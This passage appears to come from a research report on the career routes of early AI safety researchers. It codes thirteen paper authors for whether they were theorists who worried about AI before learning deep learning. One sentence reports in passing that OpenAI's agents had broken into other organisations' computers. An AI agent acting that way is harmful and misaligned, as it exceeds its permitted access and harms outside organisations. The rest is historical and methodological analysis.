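Leaving OpenAI did not in itself set the theorists apart from their colleagues. Dario Amodei, who came from machine learning, left at about the same time and co-founded Anthropic. Christiano did not leave in protest. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to align current models, and said he was pleased that the team he had helped build had survived under its new leader, Jan Leike.

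Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. In May 2024 he resigned, complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. He had worked on alignment for three rival labs in about seven years. Someone who took the job because he was worried would probably persist like this, but a specialist may also stay with a subject because he is known for it, and by 2024 Leike's speciality was commercially valuable. His public criticism is stronger evidence of worry, since people rarely gain by attacking a former employer, but it only shows what he cared about in 2024. His 2016 thesis is better evidence of what he cared about when DeepMind hired him.

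Departures also give a lopsided picture of the teams, because people who leave in a dispute are more likely to explain themselves than people who stay or who leave for better pay. To show that the entrants behaved differently, one would need to know how often reliability researchers in the same labs resigned over safety or gave up good jobs to work on a neglected problem.

Christiano's later jobs took him further from building models. ARC began testing whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic had dangerous capabilities, and he then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor.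 Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he would also be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

It is less clear whether Christiano was still running ARC in 2026. In the June version of *Paul Christiano*, his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he wrote that he "previously ran" ARC, but in the August version he called himself its executive director. Patel (2026) also introduced him as ARC's head in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, so he had probably returned to the post by then.

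Christiano's reasons for joining the OpenAI board had little to do with the appeal of deep learning. He had told Bergal (2019) that there was no good evidence for confident pessimism about AI. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to make that risk acceptable. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could still reduce it. By then OpenAI's own agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which could alarm people with no background in alignment theory. Christiano's worry had been far more unusual in December 2010, when he posted about unfriendly AI on LessWrong.

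## How many people fit the pattern

Dated documents show that Christiano and Leike both wrote about the dangers of advanced AI before their first deep learning papers. Their careers show that this route into the labs existed, but two cases can't show how many people took it. The six people mentioned most often can't show this either, because most of them are mentioned for having taken that route.

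A fairer method is to take everyone named on a few influential papers, whatever their motives, and apply the four conditions for a theorist entrant: training in a theoretical field, worry about advanced AI before learning deep learning, learning it afterwards, and a post in a lab. Three papers from the period are obvious choices. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways machine learning systems can cause accidents. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human preferences in 2017, and Leike and colleagues published their agenda for reward modeling in 2018. Each paper has six authors, and five people appear on two papers, which leaves 13 people in total.

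### Thirteen authors

On a strict reading, a person fits the pattern only if there is clear evidence for all four conditions. On a loose reading, training in any other field counts, as does any recorded interest in the risks or importance of human-level AI, and the person can have either founded or joined a lab. Authorship of one of the three papers is also enough evidence here that someone had learned deep learning.

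| Author | Papers | Field before deep learning | Worry recorded first | Retrained | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2016, 2017 | Mathematics, theoretical computer science | Yes, from 2010 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Jan Leike | 2017, 2018 | Software verification, universal AI theory | Yes, by 2016 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Tom Everitt | 2018 | Universal AI theory | Yes, by 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Pass |
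| Shane Legg | 2017, 2018 | Universal AI theory | Yes, by 2008 | Unknown | Fail (founder) | Pass |
| Dario Amodei | 2016, 2017 | Physics, biophysics | Partly, in 2013 | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2016 | Computer science, including AI | Partly, in 2013 | Unknown | Fail | Pass |
| Tom Brown | 2017 | Engineering | Partly, by his own later account | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Chris Olah | 2016 | No degree | Unknown | Unknown | Fail | Unknown |
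| John Schulman | 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dan Mané | 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Miljan Martic | 2017, 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| David Krueger | 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vishal Maini | 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only 2 of the 13 people (15 per cent), Christiano and Leike, fit the pattern on the strict reading. Seven (54 per cent) fit it on the loose reading. Counting author places instead of people raises the shares to 22 and 61 per cent.

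The share of people who fit the pattern depends as much on the unknown results as on the definition used. The strict share is 15 per cent, but it would rise to 62 per cent if all six people with an unknown strict result passed. The loose share could be anything from 54 to 100 per cent. Different coders could therefore conclude that either a few or most of the 13 people fit the pattern.

Legg and Everitt are close cases. Legg fails the strict reading only because he founded his lab, and Everitt is uncertain only because his work on incentives gave him less need to change methods. Counting both would raise the strict total from two to four. Olah is further from the pattern, since he entered machine learning without a degree and recalls in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad* that many of his early contributions to the field were illustrations. Schulman had published a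 deep reinforcement learning method by 2015, which the 2017 team used, but this report has no information on what he studied or believed before then.

### Amodei and Steinhardt in 2013

Amodei came to OpenAI from machine learning jobs at Baidu and Google, but he had trained as a physicist. In October 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, where Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science. That month he, Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI to argue about MIRI's strategy. MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014) describes the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community.

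Amodei and Steinhardt doubted MIRI's account of the danger. Yudkowsky described an AI that covers the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness, and Amodei and Steinhardt thought failures of this kind implausible. They also expected people could examine the internal state of a question-answering AI without too much difficulty.

Still, they had clearly thought about the subject before. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky says he often talked with both of them about what MIRI was doing wrong. Steinhardt agreed that making a superintelligence safe would take much more work than making a Mars rover safe. Both men meet the worry condition if it requires only repeated, serious attention to the existential-risk argument, but not if it requires accepting the argument.

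The transcript also mentions a "Paul", evidently Christiano, who was developing mathematics from a November 2012 MIRI workshop. At least three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* were therefore in contact with the alignment side more than two years before it was published. The paper lists these three under Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley, and the other three under Google Brain or OpenAI, so sorting them by employer would show nobody from the alignment side.

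In a conversation among its co-founders that Anthropic recorded, one of them, apparently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time, so he and Amodei wanted credible authors from several institutions and a list of problems that people would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature. He talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thinks the paper mattered more for building a consensus than for its choice of problems.

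Steinhardt had recommended a similar approach in January 2014. According to notes published by MIRI (2014), he told Muehlhauser that he would motivate AI safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. He would then conclude that engineers must learn to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted an argument like this, but said that some people weren't excited about it. Amodei and colleagues argued similarly in 2016 that a productive discussion of accidents doesn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

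This makes *Concrete Problems* hard to use as evidence for convergence. Its problems resemble reliability research partly because they were chosen to be recognisable to other machine learning researchers. The author list is also a poor sample, since people who want to look credible to a field will invite its established members. However, the plan could work only because machine learning already had a literature on such problems, as we would expect if the convergence explanation were right.

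### Who leaves a record

Every author in the table with a known history fits the loose reading, since each had some recorded interest in advanced AI first. This probably reflects how such histories get recorded more than how people entered the field. Researchers often describe their route into AI safety because someone on the alignment side has asked them to. Amodei, Leike and Christiano, for example, all appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which wanted to help its listeners get similar jobs. An engineer who joined one of these projects because it looked interesting would have had fewer occasions to say so.

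The choice of papers adds to the problem, because all three are about safety and Christiano or Leike co-wrote each of them. Three papers on adversarial examples or on verifying neural networks would probably have produced a much lower share.

People also explain their motives years later, and to different audiences. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had studied the brain to understand intelligence. He said he switched when AI began to work and building parts of intelligence looked like a better way to understand it, which is what the pull explanation predicts. But the 2013 transcript shows that he was already arguing about AI risk before he switched. Both motives could be real, but anyone who read only one of these sources would be too confident in classifying him.

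Brown's accounts differ in emphasis. In IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Brown's career* (2026), he recalled friends telling him in 2014 that human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes. He thought it would be the most important thing ever to happen to humanity, and he began to teach himself about AI. An enthusiast could hold the same belief about AI's importance. In the Anthropic conversation, a speaker who is evidently Brown remembers wanting to help with AI safety in 2016. Some people told him that he would need to be extremely good at decision theory, and he was not strong at mathematics. OpenAI then told him that he could help as an engineer. If he remembers this correctly, he was a worried recruit, but he falls outside the definition of a theorist entrant because he was not a theorist.

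People who tried and failed are missing from the papers. If 22 worried theorists learned deep learning and the labs hired two of them, the papers would show only those two. The share of authors who were theorist entrants would still be correct, but it wouldn't show that retraining usually failed.

Some successful entrants may also be missing. Around the end of 2018 Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, wrote in a forum comment that she was becoming aware of a number of fairly junior researchers in industry who cared about the long term but were not on a safety team. They worked on topics such as learning from human preferences, interpretability, robustness and verification. She could tell what motivated them only after they had exchanged the right phrases with her, so an outsider would have taken them for ordinary reliability researchers.

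Olsson gave no figure, and she did not say how many of these people had come from theory or whether they were worried before they learned machine learning. She could also recognise only people who knew the phrases. Her comment is a good reason to think that counts based on safety teams are too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Cases that fit two explanations

More cases would not necessarily help, because some are equally likely whichever explanation is right. One example is Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who began studying reinforcement learning at OpenAI in 2018.

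Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone considers only recruitment and pull, and thinks recruitment 60 per cent likely and pull 40 per cent. Suppose too that three in ten members of a lab's safety team would be like Hilton under either explanation. The person picks one member at random and finds someone like Hilton. The chance that recruitment is right and produces this result is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and for pull it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The probability of recruitment is still 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.6, and finding ten more people like Hilton would not change it.

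If the member's history would occur in three in ten people under recruitment but only one in ten under pull, the figures become 0.18 and 0.04. The probability of recruitment rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82 per cent.

Christiano's history is of this second kind, because he wrote his posts on unfriendly AI before deep learning succeeded and later returned to theory despite that success. Leike's thesis is weaker evidence of the same kind, because deep learning's results were already public when he finished it.

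Other cases support different explanations. Pushmeet Kohli realised how much stress-testing mattered only after joining DeepMind, which is much more likely under convergence than under recruitment. Jakub Pachocki moved to OpenAI with no recorded worry, which slightly favours pull.

Steinhardt's case could fit either recruitment or convergence. He was debating strategy with MIRI in 2013, as a recruit might, but his own argument for safety was about software errors. Everitt's case is ambiguous too, because he was worried but also shared a supervisor with Legg.

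### What surveys cover

Recent surveys of the field mostly cover its present size and opinions. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its technical dataset lists 70 organisations with their founding dates and staff numbers, but it doesn't record what their members had studied or believed before they joined.

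AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally do not think current work is on track to solve alignment. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several surveys that ask people about their current situation, what would help them and what they plan to do next. The answers don't show how people entered the labs between 2014 and 2019. Even a survey about past careers would miss anyone who has since left the field.

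*How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people about their careers, several of whom entered the field before 2020. All eleven were at least familiar with effective altruism or the rationality community around LessWrong. The project began as an attempt to extend 80,000 Hours' interview with Olsson and Ziegler to more people. Its organisers acknowledged that they had not chosen their subjects at random and had spoken only to people who succeeded.

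The interviews are more useful for establishing the order of events. William Saunders read effective altruist writing while he studied computer science, learned machine learning during a master's degree and at Google, and only then worked on safety. Alex Turner was already doing a doctorate in AI when *Superintelligence* persuaded him in 2017 to change his subject and his supervisor. Ondrej Bajgar read an article that convinced him AI would be radically important and taught himself machine learning, but he became worried only later, as he attended the field's large conferences. Brown, who believed in 2014 that AI was important, may likewise not have been worried about it yet.

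### A dataset that would settle the count

A proper count would start with everyone who worked on safety, robustness or verification at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and the main university laboratories between 2014 and 2019. It would also need two comparison groups: theorists who joined other teams at the same labs, and people who applied for safety posts and did not get them.

The dataset would record each person's field of training, the date of their first deep learning work and the earliest dated evidence of their worry, such as a forum post, a thesis or a list of workshop participants. It would also record who introduced them to the lab, who paid for any retraining and which problem they chose first. Two people should judge the evidence of worry independently, without knowing which team the person joined, and leave a blank where they find nothing. *A genealogy of AI safety* already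 traces how the field's research directions and organisations arose, and somebody could do the same for individuals.

Publication indexes would supply some of the dates, but they have gaps. For example, ML Anthology's entry for Jan Leike omits the 2018 agenda, one of the three papers in this count.

Thirteen people are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they had been a random sample with no unknowns, 2 passes out of 13 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 45 per cent for the true share. But the early teams were small enough to count completely. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. One of the two fits the pattern strictly, and both fit it loosely.

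The labs' hiring records would be the hardest evidence to get, because the labs have little reason to release them. They would show who recommended each candidate and whom the labs turned down.
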